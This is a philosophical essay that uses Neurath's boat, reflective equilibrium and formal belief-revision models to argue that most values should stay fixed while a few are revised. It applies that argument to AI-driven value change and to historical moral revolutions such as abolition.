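# Neurath's Boat and the Pace of AI-Driven Value Change

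## What is Neurath's boat, and how does it apply to human values?

Neurath's boat is a metaphor that compares human knowledge to a ship that its crew must rebuild on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have no dock, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian social scientist and philosopher, used the image several times between 1913 and 1944, and the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine made it famous in 1960. Both men were writing mainly about science.

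The comparison also applies to values, meaning a person's or a society's standing commitments about what is good, right or important. People who come to doubt one of their values have little to test it against except the other things they believe and care about. If that is right, it matters how many of their values change at once. This question is now practical because very many people talk with AI systems, and talking is one way people change their minds.

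### The fresh start that Neurath rejected

In 1637, René Descartes compared reforming his opinions to pulling down a house and rebuilding it on foundations that nobody could doubt. The general view is called foundationalism, and it holds that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and that everything else rests on them. Descartes made an exception for conduct. Just as a man who demolishes his house needs somewhere to live until it is rebuilt, Descartes needed rules to live by while he reformed his opinions. He therefore planned to follow a provisional morality, and its first rule was to obey the laws and customs of his country.

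According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Neurath argued in a 1913 essay on Descartes that thinking, like conduct, needs provisional rules, because reasons often leave several conclusions open. People then settle on one by convention, by appeal to some outside goal, or even by drawing lots. Neurath called these tie-breakers "auxiliary motives", and he called the belief that calculation alone could settle such choices "pseudo-rationalism".

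He took his second reason from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that no hypothesis can be tested on its own. A thermometer reading counts against a theory of gases only if we trust the thermometer, and that trust rests on more theory, about how mercury expands. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions used to test it is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. So a builder cannot certify the first stone of the new house before laying the second.

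### The ship from 1913 to 1944

*Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) collects the passages in which Neurath used the image, which varies more between them than its popular form suggests. In a 1913 text on the economics of war, Neurath uses it to argue that economists depend heavily on the tradition they inherit. His sailors repair the ship with planks they have on board. Their repairs change the shape of the whole ship plank by plank, but they can never build from scratch.

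The 1921 version is the most useful one for thinking about values. Oswald Spengler had predicted the downfall of Western civilisation by analogy with Greece and Rome in a widely read book. Neurath, in *Anti-Spengler* (1921, in English 1973), answered that history was open and that people had to act anyway: "We must advance, even without certainty!" He also explains how the sailors repair their ship. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship as support. They can use driftwood as well as old beams, so some of the material comes from outside the ship. Neurath allows that in this way "the ship can be shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction" (quoted in Zovko and Renić).

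People who use the boat as an argument for caution tend to skip that last sentence. Neurath sets no limit on how different the ship may be at the end of the voyage, and he exempts no plank from replacement. His restriction falls on how much the crew takes out at one time. (The old puzzle of the ship of Theseus also involves a vessel with every plank replaced, but it asks whether the result is still the same ship. Neurath cares whether anyone drowns on the way.)

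The best-known version of the boat image comes from a 1932–33 paper on protocol statements, the records of observation that scientists use to check their theories. Neurath belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, and its members disagreed about how solid such records could be. Moritz Schlick looked for certainty in reports of momentary experience, such as "blue here now". Neurath's own example was deliberately clumsy. It named the observer, Otto, then gave the times of the experience and of the report, and finally mentioned the table that Otto perceived. Any of these parts could be wrong, since Otto may, for example, have been hallucinating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neurath allowed scientists to strike out a record that conflicted with a theory and keep the theory, so even observation records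 are planks that can be replaced.

In that paper, Neurath also thought that vague everyday terms, such as "seeing" and "microscope", are always part of the ship, and that a crew that makes one of them more precise may find more vagueness elsewhere. Value words such as "dignity" and "fair" seem at least as vague.

In 1944, in one of his last publications, Neurath gave the sailors a more ambitious task: turning a clumsy, rounded hull into a more fishlike one, far out at sea. In Zovko and Renić's account of the passage, they work in storms and high waves, have to keep dangerous leaks from opening, and do not all agree about what they are building. Nobody can foresee how the work will go. This version most resembles a society revising its values, since a society also has no master plan and cannot pause events while it makes changes. Three years earlier, Neurath had described the disagreement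 more cheerfully, saying that people who think they are fighting one another are often cooperating on the same ship.

Zovko and Renić dislike the metaphor. They object that removing a plank from a hull at sea would sink the ship, and that every sailor knows such work needs a dock. This may well be fair as seamanship, but by itself it does little against Neurath's view of knowledge, because a critic would also have to show that thinkers, unlike his sailors, have some equivalent of a dock. Zovko and Renić believe something close to this. They hold that philosophy can examine reason, truth and justification without taking its standard from whatever a circle of scientists happens to accept, which is a substantive disagreement with Neurath. Their point about ships is still useful, because a ship is in more danger during repairs than when nobody is repairing it, and some holes are too big to survive.

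### Quine and the bulk of the boat

Quine had taken up the image by 1953, in his essay "Mental Entities". (Zovko and Renić date his first use to 1960, although they quote the earlier essay.) Most philosophers know the version in the opening pages of *Word and Object* (Quine 1960), which has Neurath's German sentence about the sailors as one of its epigraphs. On page 3 Quine describes science as a boat that we must rebuild plank by plank while staying afloat in it. On page 4 he says the boat floats because "at each alteration we keep the bulk of it intact as a going concern".

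Neurath had said that the rest of the ship supports the work, but the earlier versions left readers to infer how much of the ship that is. Quine says it is "the bulk", though he gives no number, and the phrase could mean a simple majority of the planks or the ones that carry most of the load.

He argues in that passage that words go on making sense as theories change because "we warp usage gradually enough to avoid rupture". Physicists could announce that they had split the atom, even though its name means "uncuttable", because most of what they and their listeners already believed about atoms still held. Value words work similarly. The first people to call it cruel to beat a horse could make themselves understood because nearly everything their neighbours already called cruel still counted as cruel. If the whole vocabulary of blame had shifted that same year, the neighbours might not have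 understood the claim.

Like Neurath in 1921, Quine holds that our present beliefs do not fix where we may end up, though he says they limit how we can begin. But he is talking about theories and the use of words, and it was other philosophers who extended the boat to values.

### Coherentism and reflective equilibrium

Neurath's boat has become the usual image for coherentism, the view that a belief or value is justified by its fit with the others, with no foundation outside the set. Coherentism responds to a problem that arises when someone is asked for the reason for a belief, then the reason for that reason, and so on. Either the reasons never run out, or they stop at something that needs no support, or they come back to where they started. Foundationalists say that they stop. Coherentists usually reply that reasons don't form a single line. On their view, beliefs support one another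 in many directions at once, as a boat's planks do, and we should assess the whole structure first.

Statements are coherent, in the sense used here, when they explain and support each other, which they can do to varying degrees. This takes more than consistency. "Copper conducts electricity", "Vienna lies on the Danube" and "the bus was late today" do not contradict one another, but none of them is a reason to accept the other two. Neurath held a loose form of the view. He called a statement correct if it could be fitted into the body of statements that scientists had already brought into harmony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and he admitted that this test would often leave more than one option.

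The standard objection is that too many sets of beliefs are coherent, including well-built conspiracy theories. In science, observation helps rule out false theories, because nobody chooses what new observations will show, and a coherent but false theory has trouble accommodating them. It is less obvious what plays this role for values. The usual candidate is people's reactions to particular cases, meaning their sense that an actual act was unfair or unkind, whatever the rule said.

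Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that rules of inference are justified by agreeing with the inferences we accept, and inferences by agreeing with the rules. When the two clash, we change whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to moral philosophy and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from "considered" judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, and gave neither judgements nor principles automatic priority.

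Suppose three friends rent a flat together and believe that splitting the rent equally is fair. One of them turns out to have a bedroom half the size of the others. It seems plainly wrong that she should pay the same, so they revise their principle to fit that judgement and divide the rent by floor area. The new principle then leads one of them to revise a different judgement. The friend with the biggest room has always felt entitled to it at the old price because he found the flat. He tries to reconcile that feeling with the new principle, can't, and lets the feeling go.

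Throughout, the friends took other commitments for granted: that they owed each other fair treatment at all, that nobody would lie about the measurements, and that finding a flat deserves thanks but perhaps not a permanent discount. They tested their views about the rent against these commitments. If all three had come to doubt them in the same week, they could still have agreed on a new arrangement, but it is hard to see what would have made it an improvement.

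Norman Daniels, in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), argued that it is not enough to bring moral judgements and principles into agreement, because two people can do this and end up with only well-organised prejudice. In what he called wide reflective equilibrium, they also use background theories, for example about what persons are like or what morality does in a society, to choose between rival sets of principles. In terms of Neurath's boat, these theories give the crew more timber and more to stand on during repairs, but there is still no dock because the theories are open to revision too. The resulting changes need not be small, since Rawls allowed that the method might end in a radical shift in a person's sense of justice.

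### Where AI enters, and the piecemeal condition

All this assumes that people bring their own values to the test, but widely used AI systems may have helped form some of those values. Developers try to align AI with human values, which they learn about from people's instructions, preferences and feedback. The systems then answer questions and give advice to many users, whose values may shift as a result, and the shifted values shape the next round of instructions and feedback. This loop is called the co-evolution of human and AI values. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers, most of them published between 2019 and January 2024. They concluded that research often treats alignment as a static, one-way process with human values as a fixed target. They propose studying both directions together, including how people adapt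 to AI. They argue that researchers have underrated the possibility that human values will evolve through continued use of AI, but they don't estimate how quickly this would happen. If the loop is real, a developer who checks a system against people's current values is partly checking it against the influence of earlier systems.

The loop is not a disaster in itself. Books, schools and churches have long shaped the people who went on to write, teach and preach, and a new value that comes from a machine may be a good one. The boat raises a narrower worry about how many values are changing at once. Neurath's 1921 text contributes the ideas that the rest of the ship supports each repair and that the rebuilding can end in any design. Quine adds that most of the ship stays intact during a repair, and reflective equilibrium describes how the intact part helps someone who is trying to get a moral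 question right. Together they suggest a piecemeal condition for any person or society that wants to revise its values well. Most values must stay in place while a few are revised, so that people can use the unrevised values to test the new ones.

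## Why must most values stay in place while a few are revised?

The argument for the piecemeal condition has five steps:

1. People test a new value by its fit with the values they already hold.
2. A value that they are revising at the same time cannot serve as a fixed test.
3. So each new value faces fewer tests when more values change together.
4. New values from one source may fit one another although nobody has tested any of them.
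5. When something goes wrong after many changes, it is hard to tell which change caused it.

Suppose Anna comes to believe that she should always help whoever needs it most, with no preference for her friends. She has promised to drive a friend to hospital on Tuesday, but a stranger across town needs a lift more urgently. Breaking the promise seems wrong to her, so she finds that her new value conflicts with her old ones about promises and gratitude. She now knows what following the new value would require her to give up, and she may either qualify it or decide that she has given friendship too much weight.

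Now suppose that Anna began to doubt promises and gratitude in the same month. The drive to hospital raises the same conflict, but she can easily settle it by concluding that promises matter even less than she thought. A value in doubt can still test a new one, since she may feel some pull towards keeping her word, and a strong enough pull might make her reconsider her doubts. But a clash with a value she is about to drop anyway gives her little reason to reconsider the new one.

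Experience can expose a bad value too. Anna might live by her new principle for a year and find that she and everyone close to her are miserable. She would notice this no matter how many values she had changed, but it would count against the principle only if she still thought that misery was bad and that theirs mattered. So experience reduces the number of values that have to stay in place, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

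It also matters where the new values come from. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement is good evidence, because it would otherwise be a strange coincidence. If they talked beforehand, their agreement is much weaker evidence. If Anna took her impartiality from a colleague and her doubts about promises from a novel, and the two fit, that is some evidence for both. If one AI system suggested both over a month of conversations, they would probably fit anyway, because the same training produced them. The same is true of values someone adopts as a set from a church or a political party. Such a set can feel well tested to the person who holds it, since every part supports the others.

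### Finding the fault afterwards

Any test will let some bad values through, so people also need to be able to find them later. Suppose a family decides in one year that children don't have to do chores, that nobody has to visit relatives out of duty, and that honesty matters more than tact. By winter they are all quarrelling. The cause could be any one of the three changes or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities, and with fifteen changes there would be 32,767.

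Most of those combinations are implausible, and if a single change caused the problem, there are only fifteen candidates. Programmers with this problem undo half the changes, check whether the fault is still there, and halve again, which identifies one change among fifteen in at most four rounds. But the method works only for changes that people can undo at will, and the family can't restore the belief that duty is a reason to visit grandmother as easily as it can bring back chores.

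There is a reasonable argument for changing several values at once. R. A. Fisher, the statistician who founded the modern design of experiments, argued in 1926 that agricultural researchers were wrong to vary one thing at a time. If they vary seed, fertiliser and watering together, in different combinations on different plots, they learn about each of them and also about how they interact. This works because there are many plots. Communities that try different combinations of values are like those plots, so a society made up of them can probably handle more change at once than a society in which everyone changes in the same way. A few AI systems that talk to very many people could remove this advantage by leading communities to adopt the same changes.

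### What the formal theories prove

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have made parts of this argument precise. None of the theories below proves the piecemeal condition, but they help show which parts of it follow from coherence and which need something extra.

Quine proposed a rule of thumb he called the maxim of minimum mutilation: when a prediction fails and several repairs would restore agreement, we should prefer the one that disturbs the rest of our beliefs least. He used it to explain why nobody revises arithmetic after a failed experiment, although in his view they could. The maxim limits the size of each repair but not how many people carry out at once, so a hundred small repairs in the same year could leave little of the old system in place. Quine also weighed the maxim against simplicity, so a large change may be preferable if it makes the whole system much simpler.

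Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson turned a similar idea into logic in 1985, in a theory called AGM, after their initials. They treat a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. To accept a new sentence that contradicts the set, the person first removes just enough to end the contradiction, then adds the new sentence and its consequences. There are usually several ways to remove enough. For example, someone might believe that all the swans in the park are white and that a certain bird is one of those swans. If they then see that the bird is black, they can give up either belief. In AGM, the person looks at the largest parts of the old set that avoid the contradiction, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every method of removal that obeys six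 simple rules has this form.

AGM restricts which old beliefs a person gives up, but one of its rules for revision is that the new sentence is always accepted. If that sentence contradicts nothing in the set, every old belief stays, and the same would be true of a thousand such sentences. So the theory is conservative about old beliefs but has no test for new ones and no limit on their number. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also didn't take minimal change literally. Alchourrón and Makinson had shown in 1982 that if a person always keeps as many old beliefs as logic permits, accepting a sentence that contradicts the old set leaves them with an opinion on every question.

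Coherence provides a way to test new elements. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) starts from a set of elements, such as moral principles and judgements, and weighted links between pairs of them. A positive link joins two elements that fit together, and a negative link joins two that clash. The task is to sort the elements into accepted and rejected. A sorting satisfies a positive link if it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative link if it puts them on opposite sides. Its coherence is the total weight of the links it satisfies.

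If a person swaps the two sides of any sorting, accepting everything she rejected and rejecting everything she accepted, the new sorting satisfies exactly the same links and is equally coherent. By this measure, she could reverse all her values overnight and lose nothing. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem with no favoured elements one of pure coherence. In science they break the tie by favouring observations, but they admit that ethics is harder. The piecemeal condition suggests one answer, which is to favour, for now, the values that nobody is revising. But mathematically, breaking the tie could require favouring far fewer than most of the values.

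Thagard and Verbeurgt also proved that finding the most coherent sorting is computationally hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for it. A hundred elements allow more than 10^30 sortings, so people and computers have to approximate. One way, which resembles Descartes's plan, is to start from nothing and place the elements in an arbitrary order, each where it best fits those already placed. The result depends heavily on the order, because a weak hypothesis placed early can cause a better rival to be rejected. Another way, which resembles Neurath's, is to start with every element already sorted, even at random, and move one at a time, always choosing the move that adds the most coherence, while the rest stay where they are.

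On their examples of explanation and planning, moving one element at a time gave the same results, except for ties, as a neural network that adjusted all the elements at once. This supports piecemeal repair as a method but counts against the claim that coherence requires it. The network could adjust everything at once because the links recording which elements fit together stayed fixed. People whose values are shifting may also be changing their minds about which values fit together, for example about whether kindness requires honesty.

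*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) defends judging philosophical theories as wholes. This is compatible with piecemeal change, since people can judge each new value against the whole set while changing only a few.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a computer model of reflective equilibrium itself. The agent in the model has a set of commitments and a theory, meaning some principles that systematise them. The score of the pair is:

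Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the principles imply. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when the agent denies or drops any of her initial commitments. Each measure is at most 1, and the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The agent picks the highest-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

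Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process never lowers the score and always ends. It ended at the best available state in 95% of 500 runs from random starting commitments and in 88% of 500 runs with random weights. These runs used only seven sentences and their negations.

The agent always has something to stand on, as the piecemeal condition seems to require, but she may replace her whole theory, or all her commitments, in one step. The authors acknowledge that this seems to depart from the piecemeal approach that philosophers usually describe, and they suggest a rule that changes at most one commitment at a time. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared the original model with variants, including some that make only such small changes. The small-step variants needed more steps, and more still as the number of sentences grew, while the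 original rule often settled after changing the commitments once. The small-step variants also tended to end at the best state less often. The results depended so much on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version performs best.

Faithfulness matters more for the piecemeal condition than the size of the steps. If faithfulness has no weight (f = 0), the formulas give the top score of 1 to any single consistent principle combined with exactly its consequences. "Always obey the strongest" then scores as well as "never be cruel", whatever the agent believed before. So this model also needs something besides coherence to distinguish one coherent set of values from another. It uses a record of the agent's starting commitments, which would survive even if she changed all her current ones at once. Real people, by contrast, may remember their old values perfectly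 well and give them no weight.

These theories describe one agent, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community. Each member was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the members rarely converged on a small number of them. A society could therefore contain many people with well-tested values and still lack a shared set of values to test new ones against.

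### An illustration with twenty values

A bad new value is more likely to go undetected when fewer unrevised values are left to test it against. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person has 20 values, of which k are new, and that each of the 20 − k unrevised values independently has a 0.1 probability of exposing a given bad new value. The probability that none of them exposes it is 0.9^(20−k). This is 0.9^17, or about 0.17, with three new values, and 0.9^5, or about 0.59, with fifteen.

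The number of bad values that get through grows even faster, because there are also more new values. If all the new values were bad, an average of 0.5 would pass in the first case and 8.9 in the second, so five times as many new values would lead to almost eighteen times as many undetected bad ones.

Old values can be wrong too, and can lead a person to reject a good newcomer. Suppose each unrevised value has a probability of 0.05 of doing this, and that half of all newcomers are good:

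| New values (k) | Bad newcomer passes | Good newcomer passes | Good values accepted for each bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Keeping most values in place leads a person to reject some good new ones, but a larger share of the new values she accepts are good. When three of her twenty values are new, she rejects more than half of the good new ones. When all twenty are new, she accepts everything and has no way to tell good from bad.

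These results depend heavily on the assumed 0.1 chance that each unrevised value exposes a bad new one. If the chance were 0.3, only 0.2% of bad values would pass with three new values and 17% with fifteen, so even rapid change would be fairly safe. If it were 0.02, the figures would be 71% and 90%, and slowing down would achieve little because the tests would hardly work at any pace. The calculation also assumes that the unrevised values work as independent tests. If the seventeen unrevised values were really one value in seventeen wordings, they would all miss the same bad values, and a bad one would pass with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.17. The total of twenty is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to count values.

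### From pace to number

The piecemeal condition concerns how many values are being revised at once, while worries about AI are usually about how fast values change. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the two. Under this law, the average number of people in a stable queue equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If 60 people an hour enter a café and each stays for ten minutes, there are ten people in the café on average.

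A changed value stays open until people have tested it against the rest and can use it to test others, and this period is its settling time. The number of open values is the number of new changes a year multiplied by the settling time in years. If the settling time is three years, one change a year leaves three values open, and five changes a year leave fifteen. In the example with twenty values, this faster pace alone raises a bad new value's chance of passing from 0.17 to 0.59.

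The three-year settling time is an assumption. People spend part of that time thinking and talking, which AI might well speed up. If AI shortened the settling time by the same factor as it raised the rate of change, the number of open values would stay the same. But people also have to wait for situations that test a new view. A new view about inheritance gets its real test when somebody dies, and testing a new view about raising children may take about as long as raising a child.

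The law also gives only an average, and more values can be open at once when changes arrive together. If five changes arrive together every five years and each leaves a value open for three years, the average is three open values, but all five are open for the first three years and none for the next two.

Values may also take longer to settle when more are open, because fewer remain in place to test them. Suppose settling takes three years when 17 of the 20 values are in place, and that this time is inversely proportional to the number in place. With k values open, each then takes 51/(20 − k) years to settle, so values settle at a rate of k(20 − k)/51 a year. This rate peaks at just under two a year, when ten values are open. A person who takes on one change a year can still have a steady three values open. At five a year she never reaches a steady fifteen, because values open faster than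 they settle until none of the old ones is left in place. The threshold of two a year is only a product of the invented formula, but a gradual increase followed by a sudden breakdown is a familiar problem wherever a backlog slows the work of clearing it.

### Why central values count for more

The example treats all values as equal, as does the model of Beisbart and colleagues, though they say that adding weights for individual commitments would be straightforward. In practice, some values are far more central than others, meaning that people rely on them to test many of the rest. Quine described beliefs in this way in 1951, as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. A belief about brick houses on a particular street lies near the edge, where we can change it without disturbing much else, while the laws of logic lie near the middle.

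Few other values depend on wearing black at funerals, so a society that gives it up has little else to reconsider. If it gave up honesty, it would have to reconsider contracts, journalism and friendship, and it couldn't rely on what people say while doing so.

Suppose one of the twenty values in the example is central and has a 0.5 probability of exposing a bad newcomer, about the same as six or seven ordinary values combined, while the others keep their 0.1. If the central value is among the seventeen that stay in place, a bad newcomer passes with a probability of about 0.09. If it is among the three under revision, the probability is 0.17, even though the same number of values are open. Central values probably also take longer to settle, because people have to re-examine everything that depended on them. By Little's law, a longer settling time means more values are open at once.

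None of this shows that central values are correct. Gärdenfors and Makinson later added to AGM an ordering of beliefs by "entrenchment", or how reluctant a person is to give them up. A prejudice can be as entrenched as a belief in honesty. Central values need revision too, but there is a reason to revise very few of them at a time.

The most central values may be those that make people willing to test anything, such as a readiness to hear objections and a dislike of fooling oneself. If Anna came to value agreement above criticism, that could be the only one of her twenty values to change, but she would no longer compare new values with the other nineteen and so would not notice when they conflicted.

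## Is piecemeal change necessary for improvement, and is it enough?

Piecemeal change is not strictly necessary for improvement. A cruel man who woke up one day with entirely new values might well have better ones. But he couldn't tell, because he would have only the new values to judge by, and a kind man who woke up cruel would be just as pleased with himself. So the piecemeal condition makes more sense as a claim about evidence, that people have good reason to think they have improved only if most of their values stayed in place while they changed the others. Even this weaker claim has serious critics.

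### Radical changes of outlook

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, said that moral philosophy is concerned with the kind of reflection that can radically shift a person's sense of justice. In this kind of reflection, she considers every plausible theory along with the arguments for it. If she considered only principles that roughly match her existing judgements, she would end up with a tidier version of her old views.

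The philosopher Michael DePaul went further in 1993 by allowing for moral conversion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. In such a conversion, someone adopts the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche and may reject the beliefs she started with. Knight agrees in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, arguing that if people could only remove contradictions from their existing views, they would have to assume they already held as much moral truth as they ever would. Knight also wants people to look for experiences that correct their biases. For example, a white middle-class man might learn something from a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if the film contains no philosophy.

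But a person can reach a radical result without doubting most of her values at once. Someone who reads Marx might give up her respect for private property because she still believes that nobody should profit from another person's desperation. A year later she might reconsider patriotism, and after that the family. She can also imagine a whole new outlook and ask what it would commit her to, while she goes on living by the old one. This fits Rawls's description, in which a person weighs several conceptions of justice and then either revises her judgements or keeps them. He regarded even firm convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points", which are open to revision but held fixed for the time being.

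Some people do convert all at once, and for them Knight's other requirements matter more. He expects people to take other people's moral judgements seriously, and he defends Norman Daniels's independence constraint, which says that the background theories supporting a moral principle must rest on different judgements from the ones that support the principle directly. Otherwise a convert could defend her new morality with a theory of human nature that she accepts only because it suits that morality. These requirements give her a way to test her new morality against something other than her own changed values. The piecemeal condition is therefore too strict for one person in a stable society, because she can use her neighbours' judgements as a test, but she can't do this if they are converting at the same time.

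### Fast revolutions

Some moral changes look too fast to meet the condition that change be piecemeal. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling in Britain, of footbinding in China and of slavery in the British Empire. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) quotes his description of a moral revolution as "a large change in a small time". In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, footbinding went from nearly universal among girls to almost unknown in about thirty years.

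But a change can be fast and still involve few values. Kang Youwei, who led the campaign against footbinding, told the emperor that nothing else exposed the Chinese to so much ridicule. He appealed to China's standing in the world, which his readers already cared about. Krause (2011), in her review *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, objects that this is mere concern for reputation, whereas honour also involves living up to a code of one's own. On either reading, Kang appealed to a value that people already held before he started.

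Much of the testing may also have been over before the practices ended. In Appiah's account, as The New York Review of Books summarises it, people had long condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery on moral grounds without changing anyone's behaviour. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution can develop slowly and then change behaviour suddenly. Several of the philosophers they survey think revolutions are often slow throughout. One of them, Robert Baker, notes that generations may pass between a revolutionary idea and a change in a community's behaviour.

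Baker's *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019) poses a different problem for the condition. He borrows Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists occasionally abandon a whole paradigm, or general way of seeing their subject, for another. For Baker, a moral reform changes some rules within a paradigm, and a moral revolution deliberately replaces the paradigm. He also thinks supporters of the new paradigm typically justify it by standards that have no common measure with the old ones. If he is right, people can't use the old values to test the new ones, however slowly they proceed.

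John Danaher disputes this in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020). He thinks that rival paradigms share some standards, which often help people move from one paradigm to the other. Baker's opening example is the change in attitudes to homosexuality. Danaher points out that freedom and toleration were already popular ideas in Britain and the United States, so campaigners could extend them to more people. Others argued that gay people were "born this way", which accepts their opponents' assumption that what is natural matters. Danaher admits that he is arguing largely through rhetorical questions. He also shows that people can disagree about whether a change was a revolution or a reform, depending on how general they think the old belief was. The piecemeal condition has the same problem, because whether gay rights changed one value or five depends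 on how finely we divide values.

### What stayed in place when slavery ended

Anderson (2013) notes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* that during the nineteenth century, people almost everywhere came to believe in a right not to be enslaved. One convert was William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter by Francis Wayland, who argued that slavery violated the slaves' right to personal liberty. Anderson (2014) recounts in *The Quest for Free Labor* that Brisbane found he could not refute this without rejecting republican principles. He went on justifying slavery for a time but later freed his slaves. On 1 January 1863 he read the Emancipation Proclamation aloud to a crowd of freed people near Beaufort, in the county where he had once held slaves.

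Brisbane kept his republican principles and used them to test and revise his view of who has a right to liberty. He could have given up the principles instead, as the Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh did in the 1850s when he rejected the claim that all men are created equal and argued that slavery would be good for white labourers too. If Brisbane had already doubted republicanism in 1835, Wayland's argument would have had much less influence on him.

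British abolitionists relied on intact values in the same way. Their best-known emblem, from 1787, showed a kneeling slave in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Britons already had views about how to treat a brother, and the campaigners asked them to apply those views to more people. The campaigners also had to convince people that abolition was possible. According to the podcast *Abolitionist Ideas* with the historian John Coffey, people in Britain around 1700 would describe slavery as a moral evil, but hardly anyone thought it could be abolished.

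In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, however, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath brought new political, moral and cultural values, and that British abolitionism grew out of them. So several values were changing at once in the 1780s. On the other hand, opposition to slavery took about 150 years to become a widespread movement, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to another interview with Brown, so there was plenty of time for testing.

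People also needed others to challenge them before they applied the values they already held. John Newton, who wrote the words of "Amazing Grace", had commanded slave ships. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He published his attack on the trade in 1788, thirty-four years after his last slaving voyage. He could have tested it against his Christianity at any point in those years.

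### Values that have to change together

Some values support each other so closely that people can't sensibly replace them one at a time. In the age of duelling, an army officer might have believed that a gentleman must answer an insult with a challenge, and that a man who declines to fight is a coward. Both beliefs clashed with his religion, which forbade killing. If he gave up only the first belief, he would have to despise himself as a coward whenever he declined to fight.

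We can put numbers on this with Thagard and Verbeurgt's measure of coherence, the total weight of the satisfied links. Suppose the two beliefs support each other with a weight of 5, and each clashes with the officer's religion with a weight of 3. If he keeps his religion throughout, his options score as follows:

| What the officer believes | Coherence |
| --- | --- |
| Both beliefs about duelling | 5 |
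| Only one of them | 3 |
| Neither | 11 |

An officer who changes one belief at a time, and only when the change raises his coherence, will never get from a coherence of 5 to 11, because he would first have to drop to 3. This may partly explain why the small-step models that Freivogel and Cacean tested tended to reach the best state less often.

The officer can solve his problem by dropping both beliefs together while keeping his religion and everything else. The condition allows this because it lets people revise a few values at a time, not just one. It becomes an obstacle when the cluster includes most of what a person values, as it might in a strict sect. A member could then be stuck with a bad but tightly knit outlook that she could escape only by changing most of her values at once, without testing the change beforehand. The change might be worth making, but she would be guessing. Some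 people do leave sects over a single thing, such as the way the elders treated their child, so even a very closed outlook may contain a value that a member can rely on while she questions others.

### Does gradual change protect injustice?

In 1823 British abolitionists founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. A year later Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published a pamphlet called *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that slaveholders had little to fear from opponents who asked only for gradual change. The same charge applies to anyone who wants most values to stay in place while an injustice continues, because the victims suffer during the delay. In *Ideology and Revolution* (2025), Allen Buchanan argues that revolutionary struggles can drive moral progress by forcing rulers to show more regard for the people they rule.

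The best reply is that Heyrick wanted a fast change in the law, and the condition doesn't limit how quickly people may act on a value that has already passed its tests. By 1824 the British had been arguing about slavery for decades, and the values she appealed to were old. Supporters of the condition can therefore still demand that every slave be freed immediately.

This reply answers only part of the charge. Somebody has to decide when a value has been tested for long enough, and people who profit from the old one can always ask for more time. The values that stay in place may also be part of the injustice. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. Most of the slaves had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament still respected property and judged abolition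 partly by that standard.

Anderson offers a partial remedy. She treats emancipation as a series of experiments in living and argues that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected helps design the experiments and interpret the results. In Jamaica, for example, sugar production fell after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own plots. A planter could call this a failure of free labour even if a freed family called it freedom. Letting only planters judge the result would have left out the freed families' values.

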